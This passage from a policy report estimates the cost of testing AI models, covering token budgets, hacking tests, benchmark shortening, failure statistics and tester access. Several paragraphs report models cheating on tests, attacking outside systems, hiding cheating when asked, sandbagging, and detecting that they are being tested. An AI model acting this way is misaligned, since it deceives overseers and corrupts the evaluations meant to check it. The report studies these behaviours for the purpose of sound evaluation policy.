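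Even this result depends on how testers score the answers. When models could give several answers and only the best one counted, HealthBench scores rose by 14 percentage points. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient would not know which to trust. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that their scaffold or the grading model may have lowered the scores.

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, is the best example of a cheap and informative test. Unlike earlier networks, it has no weakness planted for models to find, and its security is stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts in November 2026. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra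 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts cost about $2,000 in total. That was enough for a clear answer, because all 12 succeeded, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. But the result applies only to the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

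A single break-in proves that a model can do it, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, failing all of them would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, and a larger budget might have helped it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model repeatedly break into a well-defended network. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets were different and the setup error may have helped. But Irregular's finding covers only the targets and conditions it tried.

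### What more compute cannot fix

Running a badly made test eight times gives a more precise estimate, but not of what the test was meant to measure. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of TAU-bench, according to Hugging Face. Errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on two of HAL's other benchmarks.

A test can also be too easy. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so AISI would learn little from more attempts about how much harder a network the model could break into. The institute needs a harder network, which takes months of skilled work to build.

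Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, for example, or attacked machines outside the task. The rate ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These figures are minimums because AISI used another model to find the cheating, and that model may have missed some.

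A setup mistake had made one model's task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This attempt set off a security alert.

When asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people review the logs for its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. Reviewing logs takes time, and larger budgets produce longer logs. Cheating can invalidate a whole evaluation, and it seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

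A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would then measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. They would see about five harmful acts in 1,000 attempts and about 500 in 100,000. The extra 99,000 attempts would narrow the margin of error around 0.5% but would not move the estimate towards 5%.

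Models can find many clues that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI described a test in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that hiding a test is difficult even for a specialised government body, though it doesn't prove that models usually look for such clues during a test or change their behaviour when they find them.

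A model that recognizes a test of ability can also spoil it by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A larger token budget will not reveal an ability the model is hiding, and its capability curve would look flat, like that of a model that had reached its limit. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but testers would have to use them in addition to the test itself.

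### The smallest informative budget

With a practical rule, testers would know when they can stop raising the budget. The AI Security Institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model solves additional tasks when it gets more compute. It is also working on forecasting results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. To rule out lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two separate attempts. For example, if a model reaches 30 tasks at 2.5 million tokens and 36 at both ten million and 50 million, ten million tokens would have been enough for that model on that test.

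It is hard to show that a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, the score can rise by only 0.3 points when the budget doubles. In a test with 355 attempts, 0.3 points is about one success, so one or two lucky attempts near the end could decide whether the curve counts as flat. To show that a budget was large enough, a tester therefore needs many attempts as well as long ones.

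The minimum also varies between models. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while a later version of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps. AISI had found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. Newer models generally gain more from extra compute, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, and testers have to check again with each release.

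For the longest tasks, a reliable result may cost more than a public tester can afford. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Five attempts of that length at a single task would cost about $2,300 to $42,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. A tester who has to stop earlier can still publish the token budget, the number of attempts and how fast the score was rising at the end, so that readers know a low score may reflect the budget rather than the model's ability.

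## What would it take to test every released model for a year?

The answer depends mostly on which models count. In 2025, two researchers forecast that developers would release about 15 models near the frontier in 2026. Users of a single website uploaded more than a million models in 2025. A government that promises to test "every released model" has to specify which models it means.

### Four ways to count

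The narrowest definition covers only frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Epoch AI puts a model in this group if it ranked among the top ten at release by training compute (the computing power used to create it). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for 2026 was 15 new models, with a 90% range of 6 to 29.

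A wider definition takes in all "notable" models, meaning those that improved on the best results of the day, gained many citations or users, mattered historically, or cost more than $1 million to develop. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 95 of them for 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive.

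A third count comes from European law, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reported on its search for these summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing suggest a total of about 60 models. The lab left out models that were on the market before August 2025, because enforcement for them starts in 2027, so the figure covers roughly one year of releases.

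That count is uncertain because nobody has settled what qualifies as a separate model. Google published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published one for each model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab that searched for the summaries could not tell whether the law treats them as two models. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

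The widest definition of a released model covers every upload to a public repository. Hugging Face runs the largest, and the quarterly figures in Stanford HAI's chart add up to about 1.18 million new models there in 2025. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the total number of models on the site rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026.

We can price these counts using HAL, the Princeton agent leaderboard. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks there cost $40,000, or about $494 for each model on each benchmark. At that rate, running all nine benchmarks once costs about $4,400 per model, and running each one eight times costs about $35,600 per model.

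| Meaning of "every released model" | Models in a year | Cost at $35,600 each |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 15 (forecast for 2026) | $0.5 million |
| General-purpose models under EU law | about 60 (to August 2026) | $2.1 million |
| Notable models | 95 (2025) | $3.4 million |
| Uploads to Hugging Face | 1.18 million (2025) | $42 billion |

The cost of testing varies by a factor of six across the first three definitions, a difference a government could absorb. Testing every upload would cost 12,000 times as much as testing the notable models. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year.

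Testing can also become more expensive over time if the law covers every model above a fixed amount of training compute, because more models pass that threshold each year. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Epoch AI expects about 30 such models in total by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold instead moves with the largest training run, the forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year. Either count could be too low if companies that modify someone else's model must also have it tested.

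### A screen, a full suite and long tests

Most uploads do not need a $35,600 test. Many are copies of another model in a different file format. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family has more than 460 models and over 300,000 derivatives, according to Alibaba figures reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about half as many. These include 28,531 conversions to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen itself published only 54 of those conversions.

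A sensible scheme would start with a cheap screening test. Asking 1,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.1 GPU-hours per model, or $2.80 on rented chips at the rates used earlier. Testing all 1.18 million uploads this way would still cost $3.3 million, so testers would have to discard conversions and models that do not produce text before running it.

A testing program could also prioritize popular models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. If the same 1.5% applied to 2025 uploads, the screen would cover about 17,700 models and cost $50,000.

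Popularity is a poor guide to danger, however. An attacker only has to download a model once, and new models take time to become popular: none from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Testers could check what they were missing by screening a random sample of the rest, at $28,000 for 10,000 models. They should also test the original version of each open-weight family with its safeguards removed. Most derivatives are unlikely to be much more capable than the original, although one trained on specialist data could be.

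The full suite would cover the 60 or so general-purpose models and any upload that did surprisingly well on the screening test. About a dozen models would then get long tests with large token budgets, because a strong model may not show all it can do on a smaller budget.

It would be better to give the long tests to the models that score highest on the full suite, and to the best open-weight models whatever their scores, than to choose by training compute alone. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The same method failed on Chrome. Since anyone can download GLM 5.3, reserving long tests for the largest closed models would miss a danger that is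 already public.

### A worked budget

The illustrative budget below assumes 60 models a year, 12 of which also get a long hacking test. Twelve is a little below Kumar and Manning's forecast and close to what one public body already handles. The AI Security Institute drew its data on hacking tasks from 11 frontier models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

Running the full suite on 60 models at $35,600 each would cost about $2.1 million. This estimate uses HAL's benchmarks as a stand-in for a safety suite of similar size.

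The hacking test uses 78 tasks, the number in the institute's analysis. With ten attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the most one model can use is

78 × 10 × 50 million = 39 billion tokens

The hacking test costs $39,000 per model at an average of $1 per million tokens and $390,000 at $10. Claude Fable 5.2 averages between $0.47 and $8.30 per million tokens by the earlier arithmetic, depending on how much of the text comes from the cache. Testing 12 models costs $0.5 million to $4.7 million, which brings the yearly total to between $2.6 million and $6.8 million. The screen adds less than $0.1 million.

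Real hacking tests have cost far less than this maximum. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an average of around $10 per attempt at a limit of 50 million tokens, with the most expensive attempt costing less than $60. At $10 each, 780 attempts per model would cost $7,800, and testing all 12 models would cost about $94,000. But AISI's figure comes from models released by November 2025, and newer models may cost more to test because they can use larger token budgets.

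### When to test again

This budget pays for testing each model once. Continuous testing also requires retests, whose cost depends on what has changed. The costs below use the same assumptions as the worked budget.

| What happens | What to run again | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A developer updates a frontier model or gives it new tools | Full suite and hacking test on that model | $75,000 to $426,000 |
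| Someone publishes a much better scaffold | Full suite on the 12 frontier models | $427,000 |
| Token prices fall to a tenth | Hacking test on the 12 frontier models, with ten times the tokens | $0.5 million to $4.7 million |
| A benchmark turns out to be flawed or too easy | Its replacement on all 60 models | $237,000 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that works | 600 harmful requests, at 1,000 tokens each, to all 60 models | $36 to $360 |
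| A modified open-weight model becomes popular | The screen, then the full suite if the score is unusually high | $3 to $35,600 |

An update can change what a model is able to do even when its name stays the same. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. The version AISI tested earlier completed one of them in only three of ten attempts.

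When token prices fall, attackers can afford more tokens, so a tester who raises the hacking test's token limit to match pays as much as the first time.

If a year brought four updates to frontier models, one much better scaffold, two replaced benchmarks and one tenfold fall in prices, the retests would cost $1.7 million to $7.3 million. That would raise the yearly total to between $4.3 million and $14.1 million, roughly double the cost of testing each model once.

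### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the budget without retests and changes one assumption at a time. Each range again reflects prices of $1 to $10 per million tokens in the hacking test.

| Change | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million to $6.8 million |
| One run of each benchmark instead of eight | $0.7 million to $4.9 million |
| 95 models in the full suite instead of 60 | $3.8 million to $8.1 million |
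| $19,500 per run of the suite for the 12 frontier models | $4.0 million to $8.3 million |
| 100 million tokens per hacking attempt instead of 50 million | $3.1 million to $11.5 million |
| 29 frontier models instead of 12 | $3.3 million to $13.4 million |
| Long tests in four fields instead of one | $4.0 million to $20.9 million |

The $19,500 is the upper estimate for one run of Artificial Analysis' suite on GPT-6 Astra without caching. HAL's $4,400 average is close to the lower estimate for the same run, so it is probably too low for the newest models.

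Running the full suite on 35 more ordinary models costs $1.2 million. Adding long tests in three more fields, such as biology, AI research and sabotage, costs between $1.4 million and $14 million. A government with a fixed budget therefore has to worry more about the number of fields it tests at length than the number of models it tests.

Larger token budgets have diminishing returns. AISI found that the success rate on its hacking tasks rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would therefore gain about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, but the extra tokens would cost twice as much. The larger budget could still be worth paying for if the additional successes are on the most dangerous tasks.

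If all the assumptions in the table except the number of runs were raised, and testers repeated everything once during the year, the total would be $32 million to $195 million. With single runs of the suite and AISI's average of $10 per hacking attempt, the total would be less than $0.4 million. The budget is therefore useful only together with its assumptions, above all the price per token and the number of fields.

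### When several models come out at once

A yearly total doesn't show how unevenly the work arrives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and by 17 November Epoch AI had published test results for both it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Open-weight models also come in clusters. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July, or about seven per fortnight, whereas 60 models spread evenly over a year would be only two or three per fortnight. Some of the 15, such as a small speech model, would not need the full suite.

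Testers run open-weight models on their own or rented chips, so the effect on computing capacity is easiest to see with these models. If a server with eight GPUs processes 10,000 tokens a second, the 39 billion tokens of one hacking test would keep it busy for 45 days. The processing rate is five times the one assumed earlier for writing text, because most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads, and rereading is faster than writing.

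Twelve such tests spread evenly over the year need about 12 GPUs, which cost $0.26 million for the year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Finishing one test within a fortnight takes 26 GPUs, or $0.56 million a year, and finishing three in the same fortnight takes 77, or $1.7 million a year. Capacity for the busiest fortnight therefore costs more than six times as much as capacity for the average one.

With 26 GPUs, the tests would take up less than half of the year. But if three models came out on the same day, the results would arrive after two, four and six weeks, while people were already using the models.

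For closed models, the limit is how fast the developer will answer requests. Using 39 billion tokens in two weeks takes 1.9 million tokens a minute around the clock, at a time when paying customers also want to try the new model. Testers who get access only shortly before release need an even higher rate.

This is a good argument for reserving some capacity in advance. Developers choose the release dates, so testers can't book chips for the right fortnight. Epoch AI also wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Reserving all 77 GPUs would be harder to justify, since the hacking tests would keep them busy only 15% of the time. Testers could use part of the idle time to retest older models, screen uploads and prepare new tests, and interrupt that work when a new model came out.

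They could also shorten the queue by starting with smaller budgets. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same 780 attempts would use at most two billion tokens and take the 26 GPUs about 17 hours. All three models would have a first result in just over two days, and the highest-scoring model could have its long test first. The other two would still need the long test, because some models gain much more than others from a large budget.

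Short tests on every frontier release also show how fast abilities are improving. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated from tests with this limit that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. Three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, clearly exceeded that trend. A body that skipped a few releases to clear its queue could have missed the change.

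### How this compares with published estimates

The illustrative estimate, including retests, is $4.3 million to $14.1 million a year. This is the same order of magnitude as the "millions of dollars" Cottier suggested in 2025, or slightly above it. The agreement is weak evidence because he gave only a rough figure without a breakdown.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, produced a more detailed estimate in 2026. It calculated that the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, would need $84 million a year, far more than it had, to carry out all its duties under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Most of that would pay for staff, including people who write standards, brief policymakers and work with other countries.

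IFP starts with the cost of staff and overheads, then adds 10% of that for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. If the total is $84 million, staff and overheads are about $71.2 million and compute is about $5.7 million. IFP also describes a limited $26 million version of the centre, which would have $1.8 million for compute by the same formula. That is less than the $2.1 million for the full suite in the illustration, so a limited centre would have to test fewer models or repeat its tests less often.

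Whether $5.7 million is enough depends largely on the price of long tests. It covers the illustration with all its retests if the hacking tests cost at most about $2.30 per million tokens. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, running long tests in four fields brings the total to about $4.1 million, which $5.7 million also covers.

That leaves $1.6 million for everything else. IFP argues that testers have to try different scaffolds to find the most a model can do. Trying a second scaffold on the full suite for all 60 models would cost another $2.1 million and exceed the budget. The centre would also need compute to develop new tests, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and run evaluations in which a model trains other models.

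A compute budget of 8% of staff costs looks sufficient for a careful programme at early 2026 prices, but it leaves almost no reserve. Setting the compute budget as a share of staff costs is also a doubtful method, because the number of models and the length of the tests can rise while the number of employees stays the same. If the compute bill tripled and staff costs did not change, compute would rise from 8% to 24% of staff costs.

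## Can testing be made cheaper without missing dangers?

Because the budget has so little reserve, testers have good reason to look for savings. Researchers have cut some benchmarks to less than a hundredth of their size and still ranked models in almost the same order. But a safety tester often needs to know something a ranking doesn't show, such as whether a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand requests. A method that works well for rankings can discard the questions that would reveal this.

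### How to shorten a list of questions

A question that every model gets right tells testers almost nothing about the next model. To find the questions worth keeping, researchers look at how earlier models answered the full benchmark. Many of them use item response theory, a statistical method that comes from standardized exams for people. Its basic formula gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

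P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, on a scale where 0 is the middle and most models fall between −3 and 3. The question's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases, and exp is the exponential function. Software estimates θ, a and b from a table of right and wrong answers. Some versions of the formula add another number to account for lucky guesses.

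Suppose testers want to tell apart two models with abilities of 0 and 1, and have two questions, both with a = 2. The first has a difficulty of 0.5, so the weaker model has a 27% chance of getting it right and the stronger one 73%. The second is easier, at −1.5, and the chances are 95% and 99%. Only the first question is likely to separate the models. Statisticians measure this as information, which here is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. For a model halfway between the two, the first question provides 1.00 and the second 0.07, so testers would need about 14 questions like the second to learn as much as from one like the first.

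A very hard question provides just as little information. At a difficulty of 2.5, the same model has a 2% chance of success, and the information is again 0.07. Dropping such a question has little effect on a ranking. But if the question is about a difficult step in making a weapon, a government would want to keep it, because the first model to answer it reliably would be a new danger.

### From 14,000 questions to 100

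A well-known 2023 paper by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that asking fewer questions on each subject in HELM, the Stanford benchmark, barely changed the ranking of models, while dropping whole subjects made it unreliable. The paper's procedure, Flash-HELM, starts every model on samples of 20 questions. Only models that might still rank near the top move on to samples of 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. On seven new models, Flash-HELM cut compute by a factor of up to 200 and produced nearly the same ranks.

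In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) shortened MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, to 100 questions. They used earlier models' answers to group questions that require similar abilities, then picked one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. They also used item response theory to help estimate how a new model would probably have answered the rest. The estimated scores were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and almost never by more than 4. With 100 random questions, the average error would be about 4 points for a model that answers half of them correctly.

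These estimates rely on new models behaving like old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors when a model fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, and when abilities increase rapidly. They recommend updating the selection regularly with results from newer models, so somebody still has to run the full benchmark.

Adaptive testing goes further by choosing each question during the test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next question at random from the five that would provide the most information at that ability level. The test ends when the estimate is precise enough, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, 41 of the 5,600 questions were enough for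 a close estimate of ability. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) applied a similar cycle to medical questions, but started with a random question.

Before testing, Li and colleagues discard questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time, which makes sense for a test of knowledge. But if the questions were harmful requests and the correct answer was a refusal, the same rule would discard any request that models refuse 96% of the time, and the test would miss the 4% of cases in which they help.

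Newer methods try to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does this from the model's answers to other tests and other models' answers to the benchmark in question. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also estimates when such a prediction is reliable, partly by checking whether different prediction methods agree. These predictions could help testers decide what to run first, but they are a weak reason to skip a test of dangerous abilities, because earlier models' scores are least likely to predict the score of a model that has just gained a new ability.

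### Why agent tests shrink so little

For agent benchmarks, Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70% of the time. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, shrinking the tests by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives the reduction as a factor of 2 to 3.5. On the six benchmarks with published costs, the median cost of testing one agent would fall from about $723 to $276.

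The saving is smaller partly because agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, and the filter leaves 15. Each remaining task takes many steps, so it is still expensive to run. Success on one task is also a poor guide to success on another. Across the benchmarks Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that the same agents always succeed on both.

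Prediction is even harder when an agent uses an unfamiliar scaffold. In Ndzomga's tests of this case, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but they explained only 65% of the variation in the agents' scores, compared with 90% when the scaffold could be a familiar one. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for claims about what an agent can do in absolute terms, the kind safety testers usually have to make.

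The filter works largely because it drops the hardest tasks. Almost every agent fails them, so they add mostly noise to a ranking. In the AI Security Institute's hacking suite, a filter based on earlier models would probably have removed most of the roughly 8% of tasks that models solved only with ten million tokens or more. A public tester could use tasks of medium difficulty for routine comparisons and always add the hardest ones, but the hardest tasks tend to need the most compute, so much of the saving would be lost.

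Tests that involve training a model can hardly be made cheaper. The Well, for example, is a collection of 16 sets of physics and biology simulations used to test designs for scientific models. Testers train each new design on every set with five different settings, and each run takes 12 hours. The 80 runs use 960 GPU-hours, which cost $2,400 at $2.50 an hour. Leaving out a set saves 60 GPU-hours, but testers then have no result for that set. If an AI agent does the training, testers can shorten its time limit, but then they measure only what it can achieve in less time.

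Sometimes researchers can do the training in advance. According to Hugging Face, NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of chip time to train models from a fixed list of designs, so that others could look up the results. This would not work for an agent that writes its own code, because nobody can prepare results for every program it might write.

### Finding a rare failure

A simple rule shows how much a short test can miss. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it never fails in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

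highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range for a model that has not failed once. The table applies the rule and adds the chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials. It prices short answers at 1,000 output tokens each on Claude Fable 5.2 and agent attempts at $10, the average for the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

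| Trials with no failure | Failure rate still possible | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Cost, short answers | Cost, agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | $4 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | $40 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | $120 | $30,000 |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | about one in a million | $560 | $140,000 |

Cutting a test from 14,000 short questions to 100 therefore saves $556 per model, before grading, but the tester can no longer rule out a failure rate of 3%. If a model received a million requests of this kind a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers, compared with about 200 at the highest rate that 14,000 trials could not rule out. For short questions, this looks like a bad trade, because the full test would cost only $5,600 even if each answer took 10,000 tokens. With agents, the saving is large enough that most public testers will have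 to accept a weaker guarantee.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the tester cares about. Asking 100 questions 140 times each does not replace asking 14,000 different questions, because a failure may depend on the wording, and an attacker can look for wording that causes one. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the possible failure rate doubles to 6/n.

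Perlitz and colleagues sample benchmark questions for a different purpose from safety testing. They write that "we do not care about, for instance, which example makes the model fail". A safety tester needs that example to judge how serious the failure is and to let the developer fix it.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a failure by concentrating on requests that made similar models fail. One harmful answer is enough to show that a failure is possible, so a targeted search may need few trials. But the failure rate in such a search would probably overstate the rate in ordinary use, so testers who also need to estimate the ordinary rate have to test a random sample of ordinary requests.

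### Stopping early without missing a rare success

By default, the British stopping tool described earlier ends a test once it can place the score within a range of five percentage points. This is risky when a model shows a dangerous ability only occasionally, because a long series of failures can look like a precise score of zero.

As a safeguard, the tool therefore multiplies the width of the range by five before deciding whether to stop if the estimated success rate is below a threshold, normally 1%. *Knowing When to Stop* tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65% and a limit of 2,000 attempts. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

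A model that succeeds 0.65% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all of 120 independent attempts, but only a 0.3% chance of failing all of 910. The extra protection reduced the saving from 94% to about 55%. The trials in which the tool saved 57 to 97% of attempts did not test the safeguard, because even the weakest model in them scored about 5%, so their larger savings are a poor guide for tests of very rare abilities.

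The safeguard works only for scores near the bottom of the scale, so it depends on what testers count as a success. A model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests scores near the top if refusals count as successes, and the tool stops testing quickly. If testers count harmful answers instead, the same model scores 0.5% and the tool keeps testing.

### Forecasting an expensive result from cheap runs

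Long agent tests would become much cheaper if testers could predict the result at 50 million tokens from runs limited to 2.5 million, a twentieth as many. They could plot how capability changes with the token limit in smaller runs, then extend the curve to the larger limit. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks with one million tokens and 45 with ten million, the simplest forecast is 60 with 100 million.

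The AI Security Institute is working on such forecasts but still lists their feasibility as an open question. Because newer models gain more from additional compute, a forecast based on past models would tend to underestimate the next one. Forecasts can also mislead when a task needs a minimum amount of compute. The simulated network "The Last Ones" needs at least 30 million tokens, so runs below that minimum would have shown only failures, and extrapolating from them would have predicted more failures.

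Measuring partial progress could help with such tasks. An agent that completes ten of the network's 32 steps on a small budget has shown more ability than one that completes two, even though neither finishes. Testers could also check their forecasts by running a random selection of tasks with the full budget. Until such checks show that forecasts are accurate for new models, it would be safer to use them to decide which model gets its long test first than to excuse a model from the test.

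### Sharing results and dividing the work

Different groups often pay to run the same model on the same test. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a common format and a public database so that groups can reuse each other's results. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The researchers estimate that repeating its evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests and repeated runs.

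On agent benchmarks, Ndzomga's filter would save about 60% of the cost, while using every result twice would save 50%. For these benchmarks, that casts doubt on Hugging Face's claim that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all methods of shortening tests combined. But sharing results has a big advantage for safety work, because testers don't have to drop the hardest tasks. It also helps them shorten other tests, since item response theory requires each model's result on each question, and most benchmarks publish only totals.

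A shared score is useful only if others know how the tester obtained it. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8% with another. Yet only 23% of the database's records, on average across its 31 reporting formats, give the maximum number of tokens, which makes many of the low scores hard to interpret.

Repeating a test can also reveal mistakes. When Batzner and colleagues reran some of HELM's tests, they found that the official records for one reasoning test contained empty answers from Pythia, an open model, which had been counted as wrong. In their rerun, Pythia produced text and scored above zero. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same error would make a model look harmless. It would be sensible to rerun a small random sample of any important test before relying on its result.

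Governments could also divide the work. In the earlier budget, long tests of 12 frontier models in four fields cost $1.9 million to $18.7 million a year. If four countries each took one field, each would pay a quarter of that. Countries could also run the same test and combine their trials. If three countries each saw no failures in 1,000 independent trials, combining the results would lower the highest plausible failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, provided they had tested the same version of the model with the same settings. The AI Security Institute says it is sharing its work on compute budgets with international partners, which could make it easier to agree on those settings.

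The most sensitive tests are the hardest to share. Published questions can end up in training data, and a correct answer about a weapon may be dangerous. Governments could share the scores, token budgets and number of attempts without the questions or answers, but others would have to trust the grading.

Governments could also exchange tables that identify each question only by a code and record which models got it right. Item response theory does not need the text of the questions, so partners could use these tables to find the most informative questions and see where a new model differs from earlier ones. But if a table included open-weight models, attackers could use it to choose which one to download, so governments would probably have to keep even these results among themselves.

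## What access to the models do public testers need?

Public testers need more than chips to test a closed model. The developer keeps the weights, so testers have to send every prompt to the developer's machines. The developer decides how many prompts to answer, which version of the model answers them, and how much of the model's working the testers see. Testers can run open-weight models on their own chips, which avoids this problem.

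*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

### What each level of access lets testers find out

The lowest level of access is the public API, which ordinary customers pay to use. It works well for checking a released model's safeguards, since most attackers will face the same ones, but poorly for measuring ability, because refusals can hide what the model can do. The developer risks almost nothing, because testers see only what every customer sees. However, testing can start only after release, when someone may already have used the model to do harm.

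A tester who sends hundreds of requests for help with weapons looks like an attacker, and the developer may close the account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research, which would help with this.

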